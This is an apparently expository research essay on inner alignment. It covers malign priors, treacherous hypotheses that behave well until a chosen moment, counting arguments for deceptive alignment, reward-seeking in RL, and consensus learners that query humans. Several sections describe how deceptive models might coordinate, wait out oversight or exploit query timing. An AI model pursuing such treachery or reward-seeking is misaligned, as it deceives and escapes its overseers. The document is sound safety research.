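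A variation on the case does depend on how the learner combines hypotheses. Suppose Dr Nefarious makes a deal with a malign hypothesis inside a Bayesian mixture. They don't need to communicate, because each predicts the other well enough. He produces a string of 50 bits that looks random to everyone else, and the hypothesis predicts it perfectly. If its rivals give each bit a probability of one half, its weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. In return, the hypothesis later makes forecasts that help him. He could not reward a member of an ensemble this way, because accurate predictions would not increase its weight.

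David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that Christiano's worry doesn't need a mixture either. He imagines a single honest "oracle", a superintelligent machine that predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether the President will look back with approval on a war with an alien civilisation or on giving in to the aliens' demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the oracle calculates that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little computing power to run. The creators of these simulations have values closer to the aliens' and want to influence real oracles, so they would make the simulated President appear to approve of surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender will win approval, and humanity surrenders.

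Ten separately built oracles that reasoned this way would agree, so averaging their answers would not help. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask only for a probability, because the decision should also depend on how much is at stake in each possible world. Humanity's choice matters little if it is in a simulation that takes few resources to run, but in the real world the future of whole planets depends on that choice. Humanity should therefore give far more weight to what would happen in the real world, even if it thinks a simulation more likely. Matolcsi admits that none of this will probably matter in practice for some time. A similar remedy works for the town, because Dr Nefarious gains nothing from his threat if he can predict that the town will refuse to pay regardless of the forecast.

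## Testing the claim that the simplest hypothesis dominates

Researchers use "dominate" in two senses. The first is *multiplicative dominance*, the theorem behind the log(1/*w*) bound, which says that a mixture dominates each of its members, however long the member's program. The second is *posterior concentration*, where one hypothesis dominates the mixture by holding most of the posterior weight. No theorem guarantees that posterior concentration will happen, or that the hypothesis with the most weight will be the simplest one that fits the data.

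After 100 flips of the coin, rule A had 99.1% of the weight. Multiplicative dominance held for rules A, B and C. Simplicity did not contribute to rule A's lead, because all three rules started with equal weights.

The prior gives simpler programs more weight. If two programs always make the same forecasts and one is ten bits longer, the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight and keeps that advantage forever, because no observation favors either program. But if the shorter program's log loss is 0.01 bits a day higher, the two have equal weight after 1,000 days.

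### Weight on a family of programs

Even among programs that fit the data equally well, the shortest may hold only a small part of the weight. Suppose we add 20 unused bits to a 100-bit program. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways to fill in those bits. Each padded version has about a millionth of the original's weight, so together they weigh as much as the original.

In general, up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> variants that are each *k* bits longer can together match the original's weight. There are usually fewer variants, because some of the extra bits have to mark where the padding ends. If 9 of the 20 extra bits encode the padding's length, only 2<sup>11</sup> variants remain, and their total weight is 1/512 of the original's.

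Padding that does nothing leaves the forecasts unchanged, so we can add up the weights and treat the family as one hypothesis. But extra bits can also change what a program does. For example, 20 bits can name any one of about a million days, and with a little more code, a program could forecast honestly on every day except the one named. This gives about a million hypotheses, each of which betrays the town on a different day within a span of about 2,900 years.

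Christiano used this idea in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding "garbage bits" or useful bits to it gives around 2<sup>100</sup> treacherous programs that are no longer than the honest one. Cohen pointed out that a single hypothesis with *n* times the truth's weight does not need *n* corrections. The same is true of a family of programs that differ only in their garbage bits, because they all err on the same day. But if the extra bits determine the day, the programs err on different days, and each mistake exposes only one of them.

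### Following one hypothesis instead of the mixture

A family of hypotheses like this harms a learner that follows only the MAP hypothesis far more than it harms a full mixture. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses forecast whether the river will be high or low each day, and one of them is true. Each of the other 1,023 is wrong on exactly one day, a different day for each. The prior weights are almost equal, but each false hypothesis has slightly more weight than the true one, and those that fail earliest have the most.

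The MAP learner follows the heaviest hypothesis on day 1 and predicts the river wrongly. It switches to the next heaviest, which fails on day 2, and continues this way for 1,023 mistakes in a row. In the mixture, only one of the 1,024 hypotheses is wrong on day 1, so the wrong outcome gets a probability of about 0.1%. That probability rises as hypotheses are eliminated, reaching 50% on the last day, when two are left. The mixture's total log loss is 10 bits, the maximum under the log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*) bound. A town that acted on the outcome the mixture rated likelier would have been right on each of the first 1,022 days.

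Christiano proposed the *N*-hypotheses example, and Cohen used it to compare the two learners. The mixture's error bound is logarithmic in 1/*w*, where *w* is the prior weight of the truth, while the MAP learner's is proportional to 1/*w*. At most 1/*w* hypotheses can have a prior weight of *w* or more, and in the worst case the MAP learner follows nearly all of them before it reaches the truth. If *w* is 2<sup>-50</sup>, the mixture can lose at most 50 bits, but the MAP learner could make 10<sup>15</sup> mistakes.

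Cohen thinks this worst case is "pretty preposterous" at the start of learning. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half the hypotheses that outweigh the truth will probably have predicted some other text. If each observation removes half of them, 10<sup>15</sup> hypotheses are gone after about 50 observations, and the MAP learner does almost as well as the mixture. Cohen also expects many treacherous hypotheses to make mistakes at the same especially important moments, so one shared mistake would remove many of them.

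Christiano replied that the fast phase must end if there are any competent treacherous hypotheses, because they will err less than once in any feasible amount of training. Halving then stops, and what matters is the ratio of treacherous weight to honest weight. Christiano would not be surprised if an honest model's trillion-bit description were 100 bits longer than a treacherous model's. That difference is one part in ten billion, but it would give the treacherous model about 10<sup>30</sup> times the weight.

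Each is right about a different stage of learning, but the second stage matters more for safety. A trained neural network is also at a disadvantage to the MAP learner, because no second hypothesis takes over when the network makes a mistake.

### Whether treacherous programs are shorter

Cohen's best guess is that honest programs are shorter than treacherous ones. A treacherous program has to work out the truth to predict well, and it also has to decide when to lie. Cohen argues that the part that works out the truth must, as a program on its own, be simpler than the whole.

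Christiano answered that a part can be more complex than the whole. A program might run a short program X, then run X's output as a second program, which can be very long even if X is short. For example, a few lines of code can print every 1,000-bit string, but most of those strings have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. In the universal-prior argument, the short program is a set of physical laws, and the complex part is a civilisation that develops under them.

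Cohen could reply that whatever reasoning produces the honest part should also be available to an honest program. Christiano thinks the whole dispute depends on this step. If it worked, inner alignment would need no further solution, because the simplest model would be safe. Cohen agreed, saying this was his main view and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong. Christiano considers it clearly wrong for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power and probably wrong for smaller learners, but he wanted someone to examine the latter case more seriously.

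Cohen also made a regress argument. If a treacherous hypothesis always outweighs the process that generates the data, we could let that hypothesis generate the data instead, find a second treacherous hypothesis that outweighs it, and so on forever. The reply was that the regress stops after one step. The first treacherous hypothesis outweighs the true process by reasoning from a better prior than the learner's crude preference for short programs, and there is no reason to expect the same improvement twice.

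If the learner's prior is the weak point, one response is to design a better prior. Kosoy proposed splitting each hypothesis into the laws of a universe and the rule that turns events there into observations. The laws would be penalized for their length as usual, but a randomly chosen simple machine would supply the rule, so the rule would be penalized mainly for how much computing it needs. Simulators would then gain little from a shorter rule for finding the town's rain gauge. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any other flaw in the prior. Kosoy expects most flaws to affect the honest and malign hypotheses about equally.

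*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* reviews the wider hope that a preference for simple models would exclude *mesa-optimisers*, which are models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. A benign model only has to predict the world, while a deceptive one also needs goals, planning and some understanding of its own training. Demski gives several reasons why these additions may not make the deceptive model's description much longer. Anything that predicts a world full of people already has to describe goals and planning. A model that predicts text from the whole internet may also have to describe how companies train AI systems.

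It may also be possible to turn any benign program into a treacherous one by inserting a short piece of code, but the benign original is still shorter. If the insertion takes 50 bits, an exact Bayesian mixture gives the original about 10<sup>15</sup> times the weight of any one treacherous version. If 30 of those bits can take any value, because they choose the goal and the date, the original still has about a million times the weight of all the treacherous versions combined. But a learner that only roughly favours short programs could easily fail to favour the original if the programs are a trillion bits long and differ in length by only 50 bits.

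Demski also considers penalties for computation. For many tasks, the fastest method is to look up the answer in a table, which involves no planning. But a table for 100 yes-or-no inputs needs 2<sup>100</sup> entries, and a clever algorithm can be much smaller. If we choose the smallest circuit, we should therefore expect it to contain clever algorithms wherever they exist.

A compromise is *Levin complexity*, which adds one bit to a program's length each time its running time doubles. This penalty is mild, because running a million times longer adds only 20 bits. A designer could make it harsh enough that any computation above a chosen difficulty would lose to a memorised answer. However, a person uses roughly the same brainpower for each forecast, so the total effort grows only in proportion to the number of forecasts. Any program that keeps forecasting needs at least that much growth, so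 a limit loose enough to allow it would also allow humanlike intelligence.

A treacherous program could also spread its extra work over time. If it needs a billion steps to crack a password, it can do 1,000 steps with each forecast and finish after a million forecasts. Demski concludes that we have no strong reason yet to think penalising running time helps. A time limit might even favour programs with goals, since goals help a program select which computations to run.

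### Simplicity as volume in a network

A neural network can have a preference for short programs even though nobody builds one in. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) starts with programs that all have the same length, say 1,000 bits, and the same prior weight. If a task needs only 100 of those bits, the other 900 can take any value, so 2<sup>900</sup> of the 2<sup>1,000</sup> programs perform it. Because of these free bits, the programs that perform the task have a total weight of 2<sup>-100</sup>, the same as an explicit preference for short programs would give.

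In a network, the parameters take the place of the program's bits. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, each equally likely to lie anywhere in a fixed range. One function requires 10 of them to stay within a particular tenth of the range and is unaffected by the other 90. It therefore takes up a fraction 10<sup>-10</sup> of the parameter space. Its description length is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction, or about 33 bits. Another function that requires 20 parameters to stay within a tenth of the range has a description length of about 66 bits and takes up one ten-billionth as much of the space.

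Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner over parameters has an error bound like that of a mixture of programs. For any function the network can compute, and any tolerance ε, after *N* observations:

learner's total log loss ≤ function's total log loss + description length + *N* × ε

The description length counts all the parameter settings whose forecasts match the function's to within ε bits on every possible input. For the 33-bit function, a tolerance of 0.001 bits per observation adds 10 bits over 10,000 observations, so the learner's total loss is at most 43 bits more than the function's. A smaller tolerance adds fewer bits over those observations but increases the description length, because fewer settings match that closely.

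The bound holds even if the inputs change after training. This is an advance on *singular learning theory*, the mathematics of how the volume of good parameter settings affects Bayesian learning, whose usual results assume that all inputs come from the same source. That theory uses the average error over the training inputs, and by that measure a benign network and a treacherous one can be nearly the same. Suppose that on one input in a billion, a forecaster gives rain a 1% chance instead of 99%, and it rains. Its error rises by 6.6 bits on that input, but by only 0.0000000066 bits on average. Bushnaq instead uses the largest difference on any input, which distinguishes the treacherous network from the benign one.

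For a safety argument, "simple" would have to mean the same thing for networks as for programs. Bushnaq expects that a mixture of programs can match whatever Bayesian learning on a network achieves, with a fixed overhead for describing the network. The reverse is probably false for networks in general, because the definition of a network here is loose enough to include polynomials, and a preference for simple polynomials is unlikely to resemble a preference for short programs. Bushnaq has no proof of the reverse even for Transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can imitate a general-purpose computer of limited size. Without one, we can't assume that a treacherous program 100 bits shorter than an honest one has the same advantage in a network.

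The favoured solution also changes as the data grow. In singular learning theory, it is roughly the one with the lowest value of loss per observation times *N*, the number of observations, plus λ ln *N*. The *learning coefficient*, λ, is smaller for solutions that take up more volume in parameter space. If a crude solution has a λ of 5 and a loss per observation 0.1 higher than that of an accurate solution with a λ of 50, the crude one is favoured until about 3,700 observations. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and predicts that training progresses from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well. In its experiments on a small simulated grid, policies progressed this way in sudden steps, and the estimated learning coefficient rose as performance improved.

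All this concerns Bayesian learning, which gradient descent only approximates. A commenter on Cohen's post thought most of the danger lies in the differences. One difference is that gradient descent has to reach a solution in small steps. Suppose the right answer depends on whether an odd number of switches are on in a secret set of 30 out of 60. Naming the set takes 60 bits, and a Bayesian learner can usually identify it from about 70 random examples. But a guess that includes 29 of the 30 switches is right only half the time. Gradient descent gets almost no indication that it is close, so it can fail to find a solution that is both simple and correct.

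### Counting arguments about deception

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger uses simplicity to argue that deception is likely. He compares three kinds of model that would all do well in training. The first has the trainers' goals built in. The second has a pointer to whatever the trainers want. The third, the deceptive model, has some other long-term goal and behaves well because it expects this to help it later.

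Human goals are complicated, and an accurate pointer to them may be complicated too. But almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well during training, so a deceptive model can have whichever goal is simplest to encode. Such goals also far outnumber those that match the trainers'. However, Hubinger acknowledges that a deceptive model has to spend time reasoning about its situation, so a preference for fast models would count against deceptive ones.

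Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the reasoning behind such arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same kind of counting implies that neural networks never work. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to label 100 new images as odd or even, and only one is entirely right. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the training images, the network would do no better than guessing on the new ones. Real networks do far better, and the experiments by Mingard and colleagues showed that training strongly favours a few functions. Belrose and Pope also questioned whether a network has a separate goal that one could replace without changing anything else.

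Hubinger replied that one should count parameter settings or programs rather than functions, since many settings can produce the same function. Memorising 10,000 yes-or-no labels requires fixing about 10,000 bits, while a general rule might require fixing only 500. There would then be 2<sup>9,500</sup> times as many settings that produce the rule, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise.

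The reply is a good defence of counting volume, though Belrose and Pope's objection is a good argument against counting functions or goals. But the reply does not show that deceptive models have more volume than honest ones. A rule and a memorised list differ by thousands of bits, so rough estimates are enough to compare them. An honest model and a deceptive one would share most of their knowledge of the world, so the comparison depends on the small part they don't share. Nobody has measured the volume of either kind in a large network.

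### Varied training and general strategies

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Several behaviours can appear among a model's attempts at the same task, so they compete in a way that researchers can measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this competition in a common training method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. With each batch, a behaviour's log-weight changes by

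a constant × the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour × its average advantage in score

In reinforcement learning, how fast a behaviour gains log-weight depends on how common it already is, whereas under Bayes' rule a hypothesis's current weight has no effect on how fast its log-odds rise. If one behaviour appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1, and another appears in 20% with an advantage of 0.5, the more common one gains ten times as much log-weight per batch. In the report's data from 318 training runs, predictions were more accurate when they combined how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with how well the grader rewarded it. A behaviour's simplicity can matter only by affecting these two quantities.

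A behaviour can spread even if the grader never rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the *Price equation*, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a toy experiment, a trait that had no effect on the score became more common when it tended to occur in good attempts and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. A trait that appeared in no attempts could not spread.

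Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Safety researchers worry about one such trait, *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, predicts that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training environments become more varied.

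To see why variety might have this effect, suppose a developer can run a million attempts. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can be practised up to a million times. If the attempts are split evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick can be practised at most 1,000 times, but a strategy that works everywhere can still be practised up to a million times. General strategies may also be simpler overall, since one strategy of 1,000 bits is shorter than 1,000 tricks of 50 bits each.

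In *Physics of RL*, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as local tricks, it dominates once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, in a nearly linear relationship on logarithmic scales.

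The model assumes that when a system gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it does not also get better at doing the task while thinking about reward. The text presenting the model calls this assumption "probably pretty unrealistic". A commenter noted that arithmetic skill carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with reward. A variety of tasks may therefore favour general skills that developers want as well as ones they fear.

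Evidence about reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of a model from one reinforcement learning run more often chose what they believed the grader wanted over what they believed users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, that did not find the effect. Neither result tests the prediction about variety. Testing it would require training the same model on different numbers of environments with the same total compute.

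### Agreement among runs

If training strongly favours one function, whether because it is simple or because it works everywhere, separate runs will tend to find it. Suppose each run independently has a 99.9% chance of ending in the same function. Ten runs will then all agree 99% of the time. If each run instead has a 60% chance of ending in a benign function and a 40% chance of ending in a treacherous one, all ten will agree only about 0.6% of the time, and comparing them on an input where the two functions behave differently will almost always reveal a difference.

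Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence that training reliably produces one behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour is benign. If we start out thinking it equally likely that training nearly always produces a benign function or nearly always produces a treacherous one, ten matching runs leave us just as unsure which is true.

Runs can also agree because they started from the same pretrained model. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the strategies a model starts with affect which solution reinforcement learning reaches. Ten runs from one pretrained model begin with the same common behaviours, even with different random seeds. If one of those behaviours is treacherous and earns high scores, all ten runs may amplify it, although another pretrained model might have led to a benign solution.

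## Building a predictor that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree

A learner can be designed to answer only when all its plausible hypotheses agree and to ask a person otherwise, instead of following its most heavily weighted hypothesis or averaging them all. A malign hypothesis then could not change an answer by making a false forecast, because the disagreement would make the learner ask a person.

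Demski calls this the *consensus algorithm* in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. It has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of plausible hypotheses, such as all those with a posterior weight above 0.01%.
2. If they agree on a prediction, output it.
3. If they disagree, output nothing and make a *query*, a request to a person or another trusted source for the right answer.
4. Use the answer to update the set, removing hypotheses that were wrong and adding any that now qualify.

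Suppose the set contains an honest hypothesis that is always at least as accurate as the others. A malign hypothesis can agree with it, which does no harm, or disagree, which leads to a query. The malign hypothesis can therefore prevent the predictor from answering, but it can't determine what the answer is. Demski leaves open how closely the hypotheses must agree. Forecasts of 70% and 71% rarely call for different decisions, but a strict rule would treat them as a disagreement.

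### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a version of this for a learner that copies a person. Suppose the river town wants a program (the *imitator*) to take over from its gatekeeper (the *demonstrator*). Each hypothesis is a model of the gatekeeper that assigns a probability to every possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The gatekeeper may act partly at random, so one surprising action doesn't necessarily prove a model wrong.

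Earlier proofs about imitation relied on the assumption that the world restarts after each attempt. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, so in their setting one early mistake can affect everything that follows.

The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The third has about 9% of the combined weight of the top three, and the fourth has 1% of the total. The top three models are plausible if α is 0.05, and all four are plausible if α is 0.005.

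For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives:

| | Close both gates | Close the east gate only | Leave both open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Imitator acting alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.3, so with the remaining probability of 0.7 it asks the gatekeeper to choose. Without model 3 in the set, the lowest probabilities would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance of a query would be 0.1. The weights change only when the gatekeeper acts, because the imitator's own actions are not evidence about the gatekeeper.

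This deliberate underestimate protects the town. If the true model of the gatekeeper is in the set, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action is no higher than the true one, so the imitator is never more likely than the gatekeeper to take that action without asking. The gatekeeper may also take the action when asked, so the total probability is at most twice the gatekeeper's own. An action that the gatekeeper would take one time in a million therefore has at most a two-in-a-million chance on that step, whatever the malign models predict.

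### What the theorems guarantee

The protection lasts only while the true model stays in the set, and the three coin rules show why it usually does. Suppose rule B, which gives heads a probability of 0.6, is true. Each head multiplies rule A's weight relative to B's by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Heads come up 60% of the time, so the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25, which is 1. A false rule can gain weight by chance, but its weight relative to the true rule's does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand.

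If the true model has prior weight *w*, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. With a prior weight of 1% and an α of one in 10,000, the chance that the model ever leaves the set is at most 1%.

Cohen and colleagues also show that queries become rare. The expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of a query at each step is finite. Queries may still never stop completely. For example, if the chance of a query at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first hundred million.

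Together these results put an upper limit on the chance of a disaster over any fixed period. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the gatekeeper always in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays in the set and the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The link between the two probabilities is weak, because the proven limit for the imitator may shrink only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the gatekeeper's probability.

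The limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is

(number of actions / α³) × (24/*w* + 12)

With two actions and the values above, this is about 4.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Each cubed probability is at most 1, so the theorem would allow a query every second for about 150 million years. Cutting the chance of losing the true model from 1% to one in a million would require an α 10,000 times smaller, which would raise the limit by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible.

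The imitator did far better in their simulation than the bound suggests. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and describes suitable restaurants for three fussy clients, using yes-or-no answers about features such as a Michelin star. The imitator considers about half a million possible models of her, with α set to 10<sup>-14</sup>. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which would have included a request, the imitator made an average of 487 queries across 20 runs, and no client quit. But the true model was among those it considered, so the simulation does not test realizability.

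Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses of their results. The designer has to guess the prior weight of the true model and should set α a few orders of magnitude below it. A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described what could happen if the guess is wrong. In the commenter's example, ten billion models have equal weight, and all except the true one plan to kill the demonstrator at the same moment. With an α of one in 10,000, only 10,000 models fit in the set, and the chance that the true one is among them is one in a million. If it is missing, the models in the set would agree on the attack, and the imitator would carry it out without a query. An α of 10<sup>-11</sup> would prevent this by keeping all ten billion models in the set.

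### How many questions the person must answer

Kosoy proposed a simpler scheme in the same discussion that makes the queries easier to count. The gatekeeper either closes the gates or leaves them open, with no randomness, and every hypothesis predicts which. The designer knows that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis whose weight is below δ.

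At each step, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict "close", and does the same for "open". If one side leads by more than ε, or the other side is empty, it outputs the leading answer. Otherwise it makes a query and removes every hypothesis that was wrong.

The learner can act without unanimity. If 70% of the weight predicts "close" and ε is 0.1%, it closes the gates without asking. Removing all the malign hypotheses could not reverse such a large lead, so the benign hypotheses alone would give the same answer. Kosoy assumes that such an answer is safe and that a query never makes things worse.

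At first the surviving hypotheses have a total weight near 1. The learner makes a query only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so each answer removes about half the weight. After about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is close to ε. From then on each query may remove only one hypothesis, but each has a weight of at least δ, so about ε/δ remain at most. The total number of queries is therefore roughly

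log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 2<sup>-10</sup> and δ is 2<sup>-20</sup>, this is about 10 + 1,024 queries. At one a day, the gatekeeper would finish in under three years.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for people who act deterministically. For people who act randomly, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, because a malign hypothesis could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making a plain mistake. With the same values of ε and δ, that would be about a million queries.

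Christiano's main concern was the ratio. He thought there was a significant chance that it was 2<sup>100</sup> or more, because a small difference in description length could make it that large. The scheme could then need about 10<sup>30</sup> queries, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second. Kosoy first replied that such a ratio would mean we almost certainly live in a malign simulation already, but later withdrew this argument.

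The number of queries also depends on how the malign weight is divided among hypotheses. One malign hypothesis with 1,024 times the truth's weight leads to a single query, while 1,024 malign hypotheses that each have the same weight as the truth and err on different days could lead to 1,024 queries.

In Cohen's own scheme, however, a single heavy hypothesis can lead to more queries than this count suggests. If it has 2<sup>100</sup> times the truth's weight, the true model counts as plausible only if α is below about 2<sup>-100</sup>. An α that small also admits a vast number of other models, any of which can cause queries.

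### Whether malign hypotheses could coordinate

Cohen expects many malign hypotheses to err on the same important days because they have little reason to spread out their errors. This overlap would reduce the number of queries. Spreading out the errors would use up the gatekeeper's patience and help the hypotheses that remained, but the hypotheses that erred first would gain nothing.

Christiano doubted that this would help much. Suppose there are two billion competent treacherous hypotheses and the town will answer only a billion queries. For at least one of the two billion best opportunities for treachery, the chance of a query must be at most one half. A hypothesis can wait for such an opportunity, so the town's expected loss is at least half the harm possible at the two-billionth-best opportunity.

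Cohen replied that the learner makes a query when a plausible hypothesis disagrees, rather than dividing a fixed number of queries among dates in advance. An attempt at treachery therefore triggers a query, and the malign hypotheses could succeed only if the operators eventually lost patience and raised α. This is a good answer if the operators will keep answering, but Christiano's argument applies again if there is a limit to how many queries they will answer.

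Hubinger described a more dangerous kind of coordination, in which the deceptive models could copy the true model perfectly until the true model had dropped out of the plausible set, then all betray the operators at once. Cohen objected that the deceptive models cannot communicate, and that one that betrayed the operators early would benefit from the others waiting. Hubinger answered that the list also contains models that do cooperate, and that these should outlast the others.

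Cohen's better reply was that waiting does not push the true model out. Models that make the same predictions as the true model keep the same weight relative to it, however long they wait. If α is low enough to include the true model at the start, the theorem limits the chance that it ever leaves the set. If α is too high, the malign models don't need to wait before attacking. But this reply depends on an exact true model being on the list. If the best honest model makes small mistakes that the malign ones avoid, it loses weight with each mistake and may eventually leave the set.

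Another commenter suggested that deceptive models might help one another without any agreement. If a model had a 0.1% chance of taking control itself, it might prefer that another deceptive model do so rather than have the experiment end. Cohen thought most would not care, since a world run by a random deceptive model would probably contain almost nothing that another one valued.

### Demski's five objections

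Running a hundred hypotheses takes about a hundred times as much computing as running one. Demski estimates that the set needs about ten members if 10% of training attempts produce a safe system, and about 10,000 if 0.01% do. These estimates are too low. At a 10% success rate, even if the attempts are independent, ten of them include at least one safe system only 65% of the time, and it takes 44 to reach 99%.

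Cohen replied that an exact MAP learner already has to score a huge number of hypotheses to find the best one, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra computation. Demski accepted this for the idealised learner. But deep learning avoids most of that computation because it improves one network in small steps and never scores the alternatives. A set of training runs therefore multiplies the computation needed for both training and use, which makes this objection stronger. Saving earlier versions of one network would take less computation, but Demski expects them to be too similar for their agreement to mean much. The oldest would also be the least accurate and would cause pointless queries.

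**Correlated runs.** The objection that all the runs may share one fault arises only when training runs replace the Bayesian list of hypotheses. Cohen conceded that their errors may be correlated, and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. He did not recommend training a language model from vast numbers of starting points and doubted that it would help. Instead, he argued that any generally intelligent system must be able to generate varied hypotheses, and that researchers should look for ways to extract them from one network. Demski asked how anyone would then check whether the hypotheses agree, and Cohen left that as an open research problem.

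**Realizability.** The honest hypothesis must be on the list, and its weight must never fall too far below that of the malign ones. Demski gave the example of imitating a woman called Sally, who has strong opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. No hypothesis predicts all of them correctly. If an honest hypothesis happens to be right about flowers and a malign one about butter, and butter becomes important in Sally's life, the honest one may lose so much weight that the predictor drops it from the set.

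Cohen answered that luck should not favour malign hypotheses over benign ones. For every malign hypothesis that is right about butter, there should be a benign one that is also right about it, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of the two kinds. He acknowledged that a learner that examines only some hypotheses might miss the benign one.

Demski's deeper point is that if no hypothesis is true, the lead can keep switching between hypotheses forever. Suppose the coin lands heads about 77.4% of the time, so that neither rule A nor rule B is right and, on average, neither gains on the other. Chance still moves their relative weight, and after 10,000 flips one of them typically leads by a factor of around 10<sup>32</sup>. The other rule can later take the lead by an even larger factor, so no fixed α is sure to keep both in the set. Cohen granted that this can happen with a fixed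 list of hypotheses and unlimited time, but expected an intelligent learner to combine its partly correct hypotheses into a new one that is right about both butter and flowers.

Repeated training runs relax the assumption in one way, because no network has to be an exact copy of the person. But at least one network must be benign and as accurate as every malign one, and no theorem like the α/*w* bound limits the chance of losing that benign network.

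**Malign control over queries.** A malign hypothesis can choose when the learner asks for help, though not what answer it gets. Demski's example is a self-driving car that asks for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. The hypothesis might also find a moment when the query itself sets off a disastrous chain of events. Demski considers this the objection that rules the approach out.

Cohen replied that an imitator copies what the person would do if they took over at that moment. If the person would crash after being called in without warning, the imitator has learned to crash in the same situation, with or without a query. Cohen's solution is to copy a person who has had time to prepare, for example by warning someone in a driving simulator a few seconds before control might pass to them. Demski doubted that such a procedure would be secure against an intelligent attacker.

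They also disagreed about how much a query can communicate. Cohen argued that a malign hypothesis can signal "now" only once before its error removes it. In a run of a million steps, the choice of moment carries about 20 bits, and it is hard to see how anyone could destroy the world with a 20-bit message. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent attacker could exploit any channel.

Cohen's claim holds in Kosoy's scheme, but it is too strong when people act at random. Suppose the gatekeeper closes the gates with probability 0.9, and a malign model assigns this a probability of 0.8. If the other plausible models assign the true probability, the chance of a query is 0.1. When the gatekeeper closes the gates, the malign model's weight relative to the true model's falls by only 11%. Reducing its relative weight a thousandfold would typically take about 190 queries, so one malign model could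 influence the timing of many queries. The problem is worse in an ensemble of finished networks, because a malign network can keep causing queries until someone removes it.

The predictor asks for help less often over time, but there may be no date after which the person who answers can safely leave. A short program can behave perfectly for an enormous but finite time and then change. As program length increases, the longest possible delay grows faster than any function a computer can calculate (the *busy beaver* function). A safe training period, however long, would therefore not guarantee that the learner has found the right hypothesis. Cohen considered the need to keep someone available a minor drawback, because one person could stand by for many copies of the system at once.

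Slow convergence is a smaller problem for an ensemble of networks from repeated training runs, but only because the ensemble contains so few alternatives. If ten networks give definite answers, one of them is always right, and the operators remove any network that makes a mistake, the predictor makes at most nine queries. But if none is always right, the same rule can remove all ten.

### Training a network to ask

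Kosoy suggested several ways to find disagreement without exact Bayesian calculations. A developer could add noise to training to produce a more varied population of networks. For a particular prediction, the developer could also train another network to give the opposite answer while still fitting the data. If that network needs only slightly more training or slightly larger parameters than the original, the data do not determine the answer and the system should ask for help.

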